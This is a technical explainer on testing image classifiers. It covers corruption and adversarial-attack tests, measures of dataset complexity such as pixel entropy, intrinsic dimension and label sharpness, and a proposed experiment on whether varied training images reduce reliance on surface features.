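Networks can also classify images from faint patterns alone. In the Fourier study, networks trained and tested on ImageNet images without their coarse patterns reached more than 50% accuracy, although people could see almost nothing in the images. The researchers thought these fine patterns were probably related to the features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, but did not test the connection.

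*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that the usefulness of non-robust features depends on how a network learns. They help a network that learns from labelled images, but they help much less when it learns in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. The paper therefore describes them as shortcuts tied to one way of training. This makes it less likely that the features describe cats and dogs in general, though it doesn't contradict the result of the mislabelling experiment.

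It is also possible that only some attacks exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) sorts adversarial examples by whether they do. On this view, an attack may succeed through a flaw in how the classifier combines its features, so a failure under attack does not by itself show that the classifier depends on a fragile feature.

Whether a feature is robust is separate from whether it is a surface feature. The green of the lawn is a surface feature, but it is robust because a small change to the pixels can't turn a green lawn grey. Fur texture may be easy for an attacker to disturb and still be a general feature.

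### Reading the two results together

Before combining the tests, the tester should decide what counts as a pass. For corruptions, this could be accuracy within a set margin of human accuracy at each severity. For an attack, it could be a minimum accuracy under a named search method and a stated limit on how much the attack may change the image. Each type of corruption needs its own result, because a network can pass on noise and fail on fog. A classifier that does badly on clean images will probably fail both tests, whatever features it uses.

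| Corruption test | Attack | What the result supports | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The classifier's answers withstand the tested corruptions and the small changes that the search tried. It may still use a robust surface feature, such as the green of the lawn, or ignore changes that alter the label. | Use images that break the link between the suspected cue and the label, and edits that change the label. Repeat the attack with a stronger search. |
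| Pass | Fail | Random damage of the tested kinds seldom causes errors, but small harmful changes exist. The classifier may use predictive but fragile features, or may have trained on similar corruptions. | Check exposure and test unfamiliar types of corruption. Measure accuracy under attack at several smaller limits. |
| Fail | Pass | The classifier resists small changes but not the larger or different ones in the corruption test. Adversarially trained networks often show this pattern on fog and contrast. The attack may also have missed errors. | Compare coarse and fine corruptions. Test Gaussian noise and try another search method, in case the attack was too weak. |
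| Fail | Fail | The classifier is sensitive to both kinds of change. The two failures may have different causes, and neither identifies the features responsible. | Check human accuracy on the corrupted images, then refit the last layer on them to see whether the existing features still separate the classes. |

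## Measuring the entropy and complexity of a dataset

In experiments by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training helped a network handle noise on CIFAR-10 but hurt it on MNIST. One possible reason is that an MNIST image is mostly plain black, while a CIFAR-10 photograph contains many shades and textures. Researchers measure this variety in several ways, and the simplest is the entropy of an image's pixel values.

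### Pixel entropy

Take a grey-scale image and let *p*(*g*) be the share of its pixels that have the value *g*, from 0 to 255. The Shannon entropy of this histogram is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*g*) log₂ *p*(*g*)

where the sum runs over the values that occur in the image. The result is in bits per pixel. It is the lowest average number of bits per pixel that a code could use if it knew only these shares and encoded each pixel separately.

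If 80% of the pixels are black and 20% are white, then

*H* = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

A plain grey image has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is half black and half white has 1 bit. If an image uses all 256 levels equally, each level's share of the pixels is 1/256 and the entropy is 8 bits, the maximum.

The dataset entropy is the mean of *H* over all the images. *Pre-Deployment Complexity Estimation for Federated Perception Systems* (Solaiman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for grey-scale images. For colour photographs, the tester must choose which values to count. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) uses only the lightness of each pixel, while *Mitigating severe over-parameterization in deep convolutional neural networks* (Gowdra, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) uses the red, green and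 blue values separately.

*On the interplay between physical and content priors in deep learning* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured the entropy of 10,000 8-bit images from MNIST and 10,000 from ImageNet. The mean entropy was 1.07 bits for MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between images, and 7.19 bits for ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.60. The MNIST value is close to 1 because the digits are nearly black and white.

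Gowdra and colleagues give their values in nats, which use the natural logarithm (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Their mean for ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels is 7.17 bits after conversion, almost the same as the ImageNet value above. But their mean for MNIST is 3.09 bits, nearly three times the other MNIST figure. Differences in how the two groups prepared the digits might explain this. A tester should therefore measure the actual test files instead of copying a published value.

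Entropy also depends on image size. In a very large image of random pixels, every grey level occurs about equally often, so the entropy is close to 8 bits. An image of 28 by 28 random pixels has only 784 pixels for 256 levels, so some levels occur several times and others never. Its entropy is about 7.7 bits on average, even though the pixels are just as random.

### What the pixel histogram misses

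Shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys every object in it but leaves the histogram, and so the pixel entropy, unchanged. Gowdra and colleagues, who use entropy to choose the depth of a network, accept this limitation because they think convolutional networks also disregard spatial arrangement. This is doubtful as a general claim, since the filters in such networks respond to edges and textures, which are arrangements of neighbouring pixels.

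Random noise raises pixel entropy without adding anything to recognise. A plain grey image has an entropy of 0, but adding Gaussian noise of *σ* = 40 raises it to about 7.4 bits, more than the average ImageNet photograph. Encryption has a similar effect. *Shannon Entropy based Randomness Measurement and Test for Image Encryption* (2011) explains that an ideally encrypted image looks completely random and reaches the maximum of 8 bits.

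Some versions of entropy take account of neighbouring pixels. *Meta-Learning for Classifier Selection in Image Datasets* (2026) mentions GLCM entropy, which is calculated from how often each pair of neighbouring pixel values occurs. Suppose the left half of a large image is black and the right half is white. Nearly all horizontal pairs are black-black or white-white, so the entropy of the pairs is about 1 bit. Shuffling the pixels makes all four combinations about equally common, which raises the entropy of the pairs to about 2 bits but leaves the ordinary pixel entropy at 1 bit.

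### Compressed size

The size of a losslessly compressed image also depends on how its pixels are arranged, because compression programs save space by using regularities such as plain areas and repeated patterns. *Computing spatial information from Fourier coefficient distributions* (2009) describes an experiment that moved a growing share of an image's pixels to random positions. The histogram stayed the same, but a measure based on JPEG 2000 compression rose steadily.

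Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, apply this idea to whole datasets. They put all the images into one PNG file and calculate

complexity = compressed size / original size

They use this ratio to approximate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can reproduce the data. No program can calculate that length in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on it. They compared 19 datasets at 32 by 32 pixels and repeated the measurement with four other compression methods. The rankings largely agreed, with rank correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95.

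Compressed size also depends on details unrelated to the content. *Reflections on Shannon Information* (2016) points out that mirroring an image changes the size of its compressed file, although a mirror image should contain the same amount of information. Compression programs can't shorten random noise, so a noisy image produces a large file, just as it has high pixel entropy.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) tries to separate noise from useful structure. It defines epiplexity as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data when computing power is limited. Random noise has high entropy but little epiplexity, because it has no pattern for a model to learn. Epiplexity still doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, so it can't be used to tell whether the patterns in the images help to predict the labels.

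### Corruptions change the measurement

*Resilience of Entropy Model in Distributed Neural Networks* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) studied image classifiers split between a mobile device and a server. The device runs the first layers and sends their compressed output to the server. A trained component called an entropy model estimates the probability *P* of each output, which then takes about −log₂ *P* bits to send, so less probable outputs take more bits.

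The researchers tested these networks on ImageNet-C. The table shows how much the average size of the codes changed at severity 5.

| Corruption | Change in code size |
|---|---|
| Shot noise | +65.31% |
| Snow | −4.42% |
| Defocus blur | −53.31% |
| Contrast | −67.45% |

The effect was already clear at the lightest severity, where the average code with one of the study's two entropy models grew from 9.62 to 11.96 kilobytes under Gaussian noise and shrank to 7.88 under motion blur. Zhang and colleagues explain that the codes are particularly sensitive to fine detail, which noise adds and blur removes.

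These are sizes of learned codes, so the percentages don't apply to pixel entropy or PNG files. But corruptions change pixel entropy too. If lower contrast merges 256 equally common grey levels into 64, the entropy falls from 8 bits to 6. A tester describing the dataset should therefore measure the clean images. The entropy of the corrupted images is a poor guide to how hard they are to classify, because noise and blur can both lower accuracy while changing the entropy in opposite directions.

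### Variety within and between images

Mean pixel entropy measures variety within each image, not differences between images. A dataset of 10,000 copies of one photograph could have a mean of 7.2 bits, while a dataset of 256 plain images, each a different shade of grey, has a mean of 0 bits.

A simple way to include differences between images is to combine the pixels of all the images into one histogram. If the images are the same size, the entropy of this histogram is at least as high as the mean entropy of the individual images, and the difference measures how much their histograms vary. The difference is 0 for the 10,000 copies and 8 bits for the 256 plain images. But it would also be 0 for very different pictures with identical histograms.

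Compressing all the images together can also reveal repetition between them, if the program can find it. PNG searches for repeats only about 32,000 bytes back, while an uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 150,528 bytes. PNG therefore can't use one copy of such a photograph to compress another copy stacked below it in the same file.

### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the images in a dataset. Suppose every image in a dataset shows the same drawing of a dog, rotated by some angle and shifted sideways by some distance. Each image has thousands of pixel values, but the angle and the shift are enough to describe it, so the intrinsic dimension is 2.

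For real photographs nobody knows the variables, so researchers estimate their number from the distances between images. In a dataset of dimension *d*, the number of images within a distance *r* of a given image grows roughly in proportion to *r*^*d*. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, use an estimator based on this relationship. If *T*ⱼ(*x*) is the straight-line distance from image *x* to its *j*-th nearest neighbour, then

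estimated dimension = 1 / [mean of ln(*T*ₖ(*x*)/*T*ⱼ(*x*))]

where the mean covers all images and all *j* from 1 to *k* − 1. With *k* = 20, the estimate was 13 for MNIST and 43 for ImageNet. An estimate of 13 means that the 20th neighbour is typically only about 8% further away than the nearer ones, and for 43 the figure is about 2%.

The result depends heavily on the method. With *k* = 3, the estimate for ImageNet was 26 instead of 43. Another estimator, TwoNN, reversed the order of two datasets, giving 15 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports 97.0 for MNIST from an estimator based on an image-generating network, and 29.8 after shrinking the digits from 28 by 28 to 12 by 12 pixels.

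Pope and colleagues checked their estimator on images of one dog breed, generated by a network with a known number of free input values. That number is an upper limit on the images' true dimension. With 10,000 images and *k* = 20, the estimate was 11.8 for 8 free values and 19.0 for 16, but only 31.3 for 128. The method may therefore overstate low dimensions and greatly understate high ones.

Noise and geometric changes both raise intrinsic dimension. In the same study, adding noise to CIFAR-10 raised the estimate from 21 to as much as 197 (with *k* = 5). For a set of printed letters, adding four kinds of change, including rotation and shifting, raised it from 3.2 to 9.4. Like pixel entropy, intrinsic dimension doesn't distinguish useful variety from noise.

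### Measures of the labels

None of the measures so far uses the labels, so none can show how hard the classes are to tell apart. Label entropy uses only the labels. If *q*(*c*) is the share of images in class *c*, then

label entropy = −Σ *q*(*c*) log₂ *q*(*c*)

Label entropy measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the image. With ten equally common classes, it is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If 90% of the images show dogs and 10% show cats, it is 0.47 bits. Label entropy does not measure how much seeing the image reduces that uncertainty.

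Label sharpness measures how quickly labels change with the distance between images. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, define it for two classes, labelled 0 and 1, as

label sharpness = largest value of |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ| / ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖ for any two images in the sample

The numerator is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they are the same, even with more than two classes. Label sharpness is therefore 1 divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels.

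The researchers used samples of 1,000 images, divided equally among the classes. Label sharpness was about 1 × 10⁻⁴ for datasets of ordinary images and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for medical scans, where a small tumour can change the label. They also found that networks trained on sharper datasets tended to be more vulnerable to attack. The paper gives the pixel scale as 0 to 1, but on that scale two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels are at most 388 apart, so label sharpness could not be below 0.0026. The published values probably use a scale of 0 to 255. Values are comparable only if they use the same pixel scale and image size.

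A single pair of images determines label sharpness, so one labelling mistake can change it greatly. If two identical images have different labels, label sharpness is infinite. A larger sample also tends to give a higher value, because it is more likely to contain a very close pair. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a more robust measure, the share of each image's nearest neighbours that have a different label, and compares it with the share expected if the labels were random. With ten equally common classes, random labels would differ for about 90% of neighbours, so a measured share of 9% would be a tenth of the random level.

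### When the measures disagree

The table combines published values for four datasets. The pixel entropies for the two CIFAR datasets come from Gowdra and colleagues, converted to bits, and those for the other two come from Deng and colleagues. The intrinsic dimensions are those of Pope and colleagues with *k* = 20. The label entropies assume that all classes are equally common.

| Dataset | Pixel entropy | Intrinsic dimension | Label entropy |
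|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.07 bits | 13 | 3.32 bits |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.26 bits | 26 | 3.32 bits |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.17 bits | 23 | 6.64 bits |
| ImageNet | 7.19 bits | 43 | 9.97 bits |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have the same label entropy, but their images differ greatly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have similar images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and twice the label entropy. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have nearly the same pixel entropy, but ImageNet has a much higher intrinsic dimension than the other two.

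Label sharpness can differ even when the images are the same. On one collection of brain scans, Konz and Mazurowski measured a label sharpness of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ for detecting any kind of bleeding and 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ for detecting one particular kind. Pixel entropy, compressed size and intrinsic dimension depend only on the images, so relabeling a fixed set of images doesn't change them.

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way keeps the distances between images the same, because each pixel is still compared with the same partner. Pixel entropy, intrinsic dimension, label entropy and label sharpness are therefore unchanged, even though a person can no longer recognise anything in the images. Of the main measures here, only compressed size would change.

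### What to report

Because the measures cover different properties, a tester should report them separately instead of adding them up. Solaiman and colleagues offer a formula for a weighted sum of entropy, intrinsic dimension and a measure of how widely brightness is spread over the pixels, but the user has to choose the weights, and different weights can change the ranking. A useful description of a dataset gives:

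- the mean pixel entropy of the clean images in bits, with the standard deviation, the number and size of the images, the number of grey levels and the treatment of colour
- the compressed size in bits per pixel, with the program and whether it compressed the images separately or together
- the intrinsic dimension, with the estimator, *k*, and the number and size of the images
- the number of images in each class, and the label entropy
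- the label sharpness or the share of neighbours with a different label, with the distance measure, pixel scale, image size and number of images.

A tester who is short of time can start with pixel entropy and label entropy, which take only a few lines of code, but should add at least one measure that relates the images to their labels. Repeating the image measures on each corrupted version of the test set and listing the results beside the clean values shows how much each corruption raised or lowered them.

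## How the dataset changes what the test reveals

A classifier trained on digits and one trained on photographs may pass the same blur test for different reasons. One hypothesis, which can be called the entropy hypothesis, is that simple images encourage a network to learn surface features, while varied images encourage it to learn general ones. If so, corruption tests should reveal more dependence on surface features in classifiers trained on simple, low-entropy datasets.

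### The hypothesis and the counter-case

In a collection of simple images, a few surface cues may be enough to predict every label, so a network gains nothing by learning more. Suppose every dog stands on a lawn and every cat on a carpet. A network can then label every image correctly by answering "dog" when the background is green and "cat" otherwise. In a more varied collection with equal numbers of dogs and cats, suppose 60% of the dogs and 30% of the cats are on lawns. The same rule is right for 60% of the dogs and 70% of the cats, or 65% overall. A network that also uses the shape of the ears will make fewer errors, so training should favour using both cues.

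But varied images also offer more surface cues, such as leads, food bowls, furniture and camera angles. If eleven such cues each predicted the correct label 65% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote among them would be correct 85% of the time. Real cues overlap, so combining them would help less, but a photograph may contain far more than eleven. A network could therefore do well on varied images without learning much about the animals.

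Both arguments depend on how reliably the cues predict the label, which pixel entropy doesn't measure. Photographs with 7 bits of entropy per pixel could still show every dog on a lawn. Ink drawings of animals on white paper have very low entropy but contain little except shape.

### A simple cue beside a complex one

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules even when more complex ones also fit the data. To study it, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph to make a single image. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label well, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

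Four networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, reached 100% accuracy on the joined images. To find out which half the networks used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photographs did not change the predictions, but replacing the digits made them unrelated to the correct label, so the networks had learned to use only the digits.

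The joined images have a pixel entropy of roughly 4 to 5 bits, judging by the published values for the two collections, compared with about 1 bit for the digits. Despite this extra variety, the networks did not use the photographs. A moderate blur leaves a 0 and a 1 easy to tell apart, so these networks would probably pass a blur test, and a tester could wrongly conclude that they recognise blurred cars and trucks. An attack would not directly test the photographs either. When the researchers searched for one small change that would fool DenseNet-121 on many images, 99.3% of the change fell on the digits.

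Another experiment tests the hypothesis more directly, because its simple cue was unreliable. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. One number predicted the label with a single threshold, but was right only 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 predicted the label perfectly, but only with several thresholds. Small networks used only the simple number and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Without that number, the same networks learned to use the others and reached 100%.

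Making a surface cue less reliable may therefore not be enough to make a network learn something better. But a cue that is right 95% of the time is still very good, and the result doesn't show that networks would rely on one that is right only 65% of the time. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the same happens with ordinary datasets.

Networks trained on varied photographs also prefer simple features, according to Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They extracted 10,000 features from the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and measured how early in the network each one becomes available:

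complexity of a feature = 1 − mean over layers of (information about the feature that a linear readout can extract from that layer)

A feature has low complexity if it is easy to read from the first layers onwards. Many of the simple features responded to colours, such as the green of grass or the blue of sky, while some of the complex ones responded to parts such as ears. The complex features tended to have less influence on the network's decisions.

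This only partly supports the counter-case, because a simple feature isn't necessarily a surface feature. A fruit's yellow color, for example, is a good reason to label it "lemon". Fel and colleagues also studied only one network, so their results don't show whether training on less varied images would have strengthened the preference.

### The same objects with different pixel values

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) changed the pixel values of whole datasets without changing what the images show. They smoothed MNIST to make it more like photographs. To do this, they averaged each pixel with its neighbours and kept the larger of the old and new values, which gave the white strokes a grey fringe. They also made a version of MNIST with only black and white pixels.

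They made CIFAR-10 more like MNIST by saturating it, which pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1. For a value *x* between 0 and 1 and a saturation level *p*, the new value is

½ + ½ × sign(2*x* − 1) × |2*x* − 1|^(2/*p*)

At *p* = 2 the image stays the same, and at *p* = ∞ every value becomes 0 or 1.

The researchers trained new networks on each version and tested them on that same version, so no network was tested on an unfamiliar kind of image. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

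| Version | Ordinary training, clean images | Adversarial training, clean images | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
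| CIFAR-10, saturation 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Smoothing MNIST lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points, and saturating CIFAR-10 to level 16 raised it by 36 points. Clean accuracy after ordinary training changed by at most about 2 points, except at extreme saturation, which probably destroyed some information in the images.

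A classifier could in principle undo any one-to-one change to the images before labelling them, so such a change doesn't affect the best possible clean accuracy. But it can change the distances between images, and so the accuracy under an attack of fixed size. For example, an attacker with a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, can push two greys with values 0.48 and 0.52 past the midpoint between them. At saturation level 16 the greys become 0.17 and 0.83, and the same attacker can no longer push either one that far.

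Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations, and neither fully accounted for the differences. The first was that pixel values near 0 or 1 leave an attacker less room, because they can't go outside that range. When the researchers let the attack exceed the range, accuracy on fully saturated images fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%. The second was the distance between classes. The researchers reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white digits until the classes were as close together as in the version smoothed over 5 pixels. Accuracy under attack was still 94.9% for the original digits and 98.5% for the black-and-white ones, compared with 89.6% for the smoothed digits.

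Networks were more robust on images with fewer intermediate greys, but this is weak evidence against the entropy hypothesis. The researchers did not measure entropy, and saturation below level ∞ changes entropy only if rounding merges some of the pixel values. Accuracy under attack also may not show that the networks learned general features, because on fully saturated images, as on MNIST, thresholding can remove the whole attack whatever features the network uses to recognise the object. Thresholding would not restore an object that a tester had rotated or partly erased.

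Changing a dataset can also lower one accuracy score and raise another. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey-scale images of clothing. Reducing them to their outlines lowered clean accuracy after ordinary training from 92.7% to 88.3%, but raised accuracy under attack after adversarial training from 65.3% to 86.6%.

### The same images with different labels

CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in both its images and its task, which is to recognise objects instead of digits. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) blended the two datasets to separate the effects of images and task. They made each blended image by averaging a digit and a photograph pixel by pixel. They then trained some networks to name the digit in these images and others to name the object, with ten classes in each task.

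The researchers trained each kind of network 20 times per task and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. If *f*(*ε*) is accuracy under an attack of size *ε*, their robustness score is

*R* = [mean of *f*(*ε*) for *ε* from 0 to 0.3] / *f*(0)

A score of 0.5 means average accuracy over these attack sizes was half of clean accuracy. The table gives the scores after full training.

| Network | Digits alone | Blended images, digit task | Photographs alone | Blended images, object task |
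|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Fully connected | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On the blended images, networks scored about three to seven times as high on the digit task as on the object task. The networks for both tasks trained on the same kind of images, so neither pixel entropy nor any other measure that ignores the labels can explain the difference.

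Blending photographs with the digits roughly halved the scores on the digit task, although clean accuracy stayed about the same. This could mean that more varied images make a network less robust, but blending also halves the digit's contrast, so an attack of a given size is twice as large relative to the difference between stroke and background. Blending the digits with plain grey would show how much of the loss comes from contrast alone.

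Training on photographs first made little difference to the networks' scores on digits in this study. LeNet scored 0.50 with this pretraining and 0.52 without it, ResNet-50 scored 0.57 either way, and the fully connected network scored 0.32 with it and 0.31 without it. Pretraining should have helped if varied images taught networks general features that they then kept.

### Label sharpness and attack damage

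Very similar images can have different labels when label sharpness is high, so a small change should be more likely to carry an image across the boundary between classes. Konz and Mazurowski derive a lower limit on how large a change must be to fool a well-trained network, and this limit is inversely proportional to label sharpness. They assume that the network's output changes no more abruptly than the true labels do. The supporting argument covers images from the dataset, but an attacked image may not resemble any of them.

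They then measured how much the fast gradient sign method increased the loss of six kinds of network on 11 datasets, four of ordinary images and seven of medical scans. Every task had two classes, and the training sets contained 500 to 1,750 images. The table shows the range of correlations between label sharpness and this increase in loss across the six networks and four attack sizes from 1/255 to 8/255.

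| Datasets | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Medical scans only | −0.23 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary images only | −0.66 | −0.24 |

Across all the datasets, attacks did more damage where label sharpness was higher. Among the four datasets of ordinary images, the relationship was reversed for every network and attack size. The overall correlation therefore comes partly from the difference between medical scans and ordinary images, which also differ in many other ways. Four datasets are too few to show that the reversal is real, but they don't support using label sharpness to predict which of two datasets of ordinary images will produce the more robust classifier.

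The evidence for and against the entropy hypothesis is indirect, because none of these studies varied entropy on its own and measured accuracy on random corruptions. Shah and colleagues examined which cues networks use, but in images built for the purpose, and the studies of pixel values, tasks and label sharpness used adversarial attacks. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how properties of the data affect adversarial robustness and found that most examined one property at a time, even though most properties are hard to change without changing others. For example, reducing the number of dimensions can also bring the classes closer together.

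### Why raw scores do not compare across datasets

Comparing published corruption scores for simple and varied datasets can't settle the question either, because the noise level *σ* alone isn't enough to tell which images have become harder to classify. The strokes in MNIST differ from the background by up to 255 brightness levels, so noise with *σ* = 40 is small in comparison. A brown dog on a dirt path may differ from its background by only 30 levels. But the dog may also cover thousands of pixels, which makes it easier to see through the noise, while a stroke is only a few pixels wide.

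The accuracy expected from guessing also depends on the dataset. It is 10% with ten equally common classes but 1% with a hundred. A score of 10% may therefore mean that the classifier can no longer recognize the classes, or that it still does much better than guessing.

Retained accuracy above chance corrects for this and for differences in clean accuracy:

retained accuracy = (corrupted accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

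This measure is 100% if the corruption doesn't lower accuracy and 0% if the classifier does no better than guessing on the corrupted images. In an invented example, corruption lowers one classifier's accuracy from 99% to 55% and another's from 75% to 40%.

| | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99% | 75% |
| Corrupted accuracy | 55% | 40% |
| Loss in points | 44 | 35 |
| Corrupted accuracy / clean accuracy | 56% | 53% |
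| Retained accuracy above chance | (55 − 10)/(99 − 10) = 51% | (40 − 1)/(75 − 1) = 53% |

The first classifier looks worse when measured by points lost and better when measured by the simple ratio, but the two are nearly equal after correcting for chance accuracy. With 1,000 images each, the remaining difference of 2 points is smaller than its standard error of nearly 3 points, so it could easily be sampling noise.

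Kunhardt and colleagues warn of the same problem with their own score, which divides by clean accuracy but doesn't subtract chance accuracy. Their datasets all have ten classes, so chance accuracy was 10%, but they note that comparing them with a two-class dataset would be misleading.

The corrected score has limits of its own:

- It is unstable when clean accuracy is close to chance. With two classes, a fall from 60% to 55% gives 50%, and sampling error could easily change that to 30% or 70%.
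- It assumes that a classifier which can't identify an image guesses among all the classes. If a blurred photograph still clearly shows a dog, and 10 of the 100 classes are dog breeds, guessing among those gives 10%, not 1%.
- An attack can push accuracy below chance, which makes the score negative. For attacks, the tester should report ordinary accuracy as well.
- It doesn't correct for severity. The simple network on MNIST-C retains 91% by this measure and an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C 52%, but the two sets contain different corruptions at different strengths.

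### A controlled comparison

A direct test of the hypothesis needs to change the entropy of a single dataset and keep as much else as possible the same. With the ten-class set of photographs, for example, the tester can cut out each animal or object along its outline and paste it onto a new background. Plain backgrounds come in ten shades of grey, and varied ones are photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as lawns, streets and beaches. If the object covers 30% of a grey-scale image and its own pixels have an entropy of 7 bits, the whole image has an entropy of about 3 bits with a plain background and 7 or more with a typical scene.

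Entropy and the reliability of the background as a cue have to vary separately, because the hypothesis combines them. This requires four training sets:

| | Background matches the class in 90% of images | Background chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Dogs are mostly on one shade of grey | Any object on any shade |
| Scenes | Dogs are mostly on lawns | Any object on any kind of scene |

The procedure is then as follows.

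1. Use the same cut-out objects in all four sets, with the same classes, number of images and resolution. Measure the pixel entropy, compressed size and label sharpness of each set, since a new background can change all three.
2. Train the same architecture on each set for equally long, with the same augmentations or none, and repeat the training with at least five seeds.
3. Prepare two test sets for each network, one with backgrounds assigned as in its training and one with random backgrounds of the same kind. The difference in clean accuracy between them shows how far the network relies on the background.
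4. Match the severity of each corruption by human accuracy, separately for plain backgrounds and scenes.
5. Run the corruption tests and report retained accuracy above chance.
6. Attack the same images with PGD at several limits and report ordinary accuracy. The objects keep their original pixel values, so a given limit is equally large in comparison with the detail inside the object.

Matching is hard at mild severities because human accuracy stays near 100%. It is easier to find the noise level at which human accuracy falls to, say, 75%, and then test at a fixed fraction of that level. If human accuracy falls to 75% at *σ* = 160 on plain backgrounds and *σ* = 100 on scenes, the tester could use half of each, *σ* = 80 and *σ* = 50. The tester must then check that people are still almost as accurate at these levels as on clean images.

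Noise also looks more like a scene than like a plain background. Unlike a network trained on scenes, one trained on plain backgrounds has never seen fine detail around the object, and this alone could make it fail. To check, the tester can add noise only to the object. If the networks trained on scenes lose their advantage in this test, it came from familiarity with busy backgrounds rather than from better features of the object.

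### What each result would mean

Suppose the networks retain the following shares of their accuracy under noise, on test images with random backgrounds. The figures are invented.

| Training backgrounds | Matched to the class | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 80% |
| Scenes | 72% | 82% |

If changing from plain backgrounds to scenes added 2 points, and removing the link between background and class added 10, the background's reliability as a cue would matter much more than its entropy.

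| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Networks trained on scenes retain more accuracy whether or not the background predicted the class, and lose less clean accuracy when backgrounds become random. | This supports the entropy hypothesis for these objects and corruptions. |
| Only the link between background and class makes a difference. | Entropy itself has little effect. Varied datasets would help only where their surface cues are less reliable. |
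| Networks trained on scenes do better on corrupted images with the usual backgrounds but worse when backgrounds become random. | This supports the counter-case. The networks have learned surface cues from the scenes, and those cues survive the corruption. |
| Networks trained on scenes do better on corruptions but worse under attack, or the reverse. | Variety affects the two tests differently, so neither score alone can settle which features the networks learned. |
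| All four sets give similar scores. | Any effect is probably smaller than the confidence interval allows. An interval of 2 points either way would rule out a large effect here, but not in other datasets. |

An easier first experiment would reuse the versions of MNIST that Ding and colleagues made, which range from black and white to heavily smoothed. The tester would train one network on each version and test it on noise, blur, rotation and erasing as well as the attacks. This would show whether a change in pixel values that shifts accuracy under attack by 12 points or more also affects accuracy on random corruptions. It can't test whether variety makes surface cues less reliable, because the versions differ only in their grey levels, not in what surrounds the digits.
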